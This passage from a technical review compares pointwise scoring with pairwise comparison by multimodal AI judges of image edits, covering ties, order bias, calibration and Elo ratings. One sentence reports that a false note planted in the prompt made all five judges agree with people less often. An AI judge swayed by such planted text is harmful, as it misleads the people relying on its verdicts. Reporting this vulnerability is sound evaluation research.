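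|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 68.3% | 87.2% | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 53.4% | 75.0% | 66.4% | 83.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 75.0% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The pointwise figures count ties as errors. Breaking ties at random would raise Qwen's pointwise figure from 58.3% to about 70%, and the gain from comparing pairs would then be about 14 percentage points instead of 25.

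The rest of the gain must come partly from pairs that Qwen's scores put in the wrong order and its comparisons corrected. Even if Qwen had broken every tie correctly, its scores would have been right on only 81.8% of pairs. The prompt may explain some of the gain, though, because the pairwise prompt has its own detailed criteria, including one for text in the image.

UnifiedReward was the only judge that was less accurate on any test set when comparing pairs than when scoring. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on EditScore-Bench, a difference of about 21 of 1,238 pairs that could be due to chance. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 9.5 points on the other four test sets, which include generated images and videos. UnifiedReward was trained to score and started well ahead of the other three judges, so it had less to gain.

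Comparing pairs helps only if the judge has to pick a winner. Li and colleagues tested Qwen on GenAI-Bench pairs in which people had a clear preference. When Qwen was allowed to declare a tie, it did so for nearly 40% of these pairs, and its accuracy across all of them was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose. Random guessing on the ties would have raised accuracy from 54.9% to about 74%, so only roughly 10 points of the 29-point difference come from Qwen's ability to tell which image was better.

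Comparisons were also more repeatable. Over five runs on pairs of edits from GEdit-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for comparisons and 0.52 for preferences derived from scores. Ties also affect this result, because a one-point change in a single score can turn a tie into a win.

In GenArena, Li and colleagues ranked seven image editors on the GEdit-Bench instructions and compared the rankings with LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes. The rank correlation was 0.36 for pointwise scores and 0.86 for pairwise comparisons.

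This test was unfair to pointwise scoring. The researchers measured only one of the seven pointwise scores themselves and took the other six from three other papers, so the baseline compares scores across papers, which is where differences in level do the most damage. The judges also differed, since GPT-4.1 produced the scores and Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons. When a single judge scored every editor in ImagenWorld, it put 27 of 28 pairs of editors in the same order as people did. Pairwise comparison may still rank editors better, but probably by less than the gap between 0.36 and 0.86 suggests.

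Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs the judge compares. On a third set of human preferences, which included harder tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B matched the human choice on only 63.6% of pairs, and a version four times as large matched it on 68.0%. Li and colleagues used the larger model for their full leaderboard. Its rankings correlated with LMArena at 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that need reasoning, but only 0.50 for edits that combine several source images.

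### When side-by-side judging hurts

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *EditAgent*. Showing Qwen3.8-27B all the candidate edits at once raised its accuracy on EditReward-Bench from 72.1% to 85.9%. On 515 sets of edits in which professional retouchers had marked every usable result, the same change raised the share of usable picks only from 71.6% to 73.6%.

The treatment of ties probably explains part of the difference, because the second test splits credit among tied edits. The tasks also differ, since any usable edit counts as correct in the second test.

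Side-by-side judging lowered the share of usable picks for some types of edit. The share fell from 65.0% to 36.8% for enhancement, which covers repairs such as sharpening a blurred photo, and from 54.2% to 47.2% for changes to light and color. Xu and colleagues point out that the correct result in these groups is close to the original. A judge looking at several versions together may favor the most visible change.

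Giving the judge close-ups of the edited region and measurements such as brightness and color shift raised the share to 80.3% for enhancement and 81.3% overall. This added evidence helped far more than switching from scoring to comparing pairs.

### A pairwise judge for preservation

Jiang and colleagues compare pairs of edits on all three criteria in GEditBench v2, which tests 16 editing models on 1,200 requests. GPT-4o judges which edit is better on instruction following and on visual quality. For visual consistency, they trained PVC-Judge, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 128,000 pairs. To build the pairs for local edits, a program separated the edited region from the rest of the image, measured unwanted changes and kept pairs with a clear winner.

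PVC-Judge agreed with experts on 81.8% of the 3,506 pairs they had compared for consistency. GPT-5.1 agreed on 76.9%, the untrained Qwen model on 73.1% and Gemini 3 Pro on 87.1%. The test favors clear cases, because it includes only pairs in which the more consistent edit was at least as good on everything else. Seven of the eight editors that supplied the test images also supplied the training images, so the result is weak evidence of how the judge would handle a new editor.

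The benchmark's overall ranking correlated at 0.93 with a leaderboard based on human votes, but its ranking for consistency alone can mislead. GLM-Image came first for consistency and last for instruction following, because it often changed too little and so left little to penalize. An editor that returned every photo untouched would do even better on consistency, so a pairwise judge needs the other criteria as much as a pointwise one does.

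The number of comparisons grows quickly as editors are added. Comparing 16 editors on one instruction takes 120 pairs, or 240 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring them takes 16 calls per criterion. Jiang and colleagues argue that most of this work is done only once, because adding a new editor just requires comparing it with the existing 16.

It is hard to avoid showing the judge each pair in both orders. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, swapping the two images reversed most of one judge's verdicts. GenArena counts such conflicts as ties, so a judge like that would again produce many ties. Comparing pairs also doesn't protect against a misleading prompt. Adding a false note that most reviewers preferred the edit people had rejected made all five judges in the study agree with people less often.

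### How sure the judge is of its preference

A pairwise judge can report a probability as well as a winner. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues try to make those probabilities accurate for generated images. They ask GPT-4o, their judge, the same question with several differently worded prompts and use a weighted average of its answers as the final probability.

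Each prompt's weight depends on the image. The method sorts images into groups by visual similarity, then uses a small set of human preferences to learn which prompts work best for each group. For example, a prompt that addresses the judge as a landscape artist might count for more on pictures of fields. An image that falls between two groups gets a mixture of their weights.

With ten prompts and 20 human-labeled pairs, the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy was 0.091, compared with 0.142 for a plain average of the ten prompts. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.0%. Better probabilities let a developer accept the confident verdicts and send the others to people, but each comparison takes ten model calls.

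The judge was still overconfident on pairs designed so that neither image should be better. Its confidence averaged about 70%, when it should have been 50%. The plain average was closer, at 66%. Confidence in a comparison also doesn't measure how good either image is, since a judge can be justifiably 95% confident that one ruined image is better than another.

### Restoring a level with fixed reference edits

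GenArena and GEditBench v2 both turn their comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two editors have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

of their comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. In GenArena's ranking for basic edits, GPT Image 1.5 has a rating of 1,162 and Nano Banana 1,056, so GPT Image 1.5 should win about 65% of the time.

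This formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would change nothing. The ratings would also look the same whether the editors were all excellent or all terrible. They also don't carry over between leaderboards. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 is rated 1,065 for basic edits in GenArena, 1,038 in GEditBench v2 and 1,164 on the human leaderboard that GEditBench v2 uses for comparison.

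The same limit applies to single edits. The retouchers found no usable edit in 81 of the 600 sets that Xu and colleagues collected. A judge that always picked a winner would deliver an unusable edit for all 81, however well it compared the candidates. Xu and colleagues' system therefore lets the judge reject every candidate and trigger another attempt.

Comparing pairs can also estimate the absolute quality of a single edit or a whole editor, if the judge compares against reference edits that people have rated. For example, people could choose one barely acceptable edit for each of 1,200 instructions, and the judge would compare a new editor's results with those references. If the new editor won 840 comparisons, an estimated 70% of its edits would be acceptable.

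This estimate needs a correction for the judge's mistakes. If the judge is right in a share c of comparisons, whichever edit is better, and the true share of acceptable edits is p, the expected share of wins is

wins = c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If 80% of the judge's verdicts are correct (c = 0.8), a win rate of 70% means that about 83% of the edits are acceptable. Mistakes pull the win rate toward 50%, so comparing edits with references also compresses the results. People would have to check a sample of the verdicts to estimate c.

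References also go out of date. Once every new editor beats the barely acceptable edits nearly every time, the win rate can no longer distinguish good editors from excellent ones. Adding a second, better set of references solves this, as long as the benchmark keeps the first set so that new results remain comparable with old ones.
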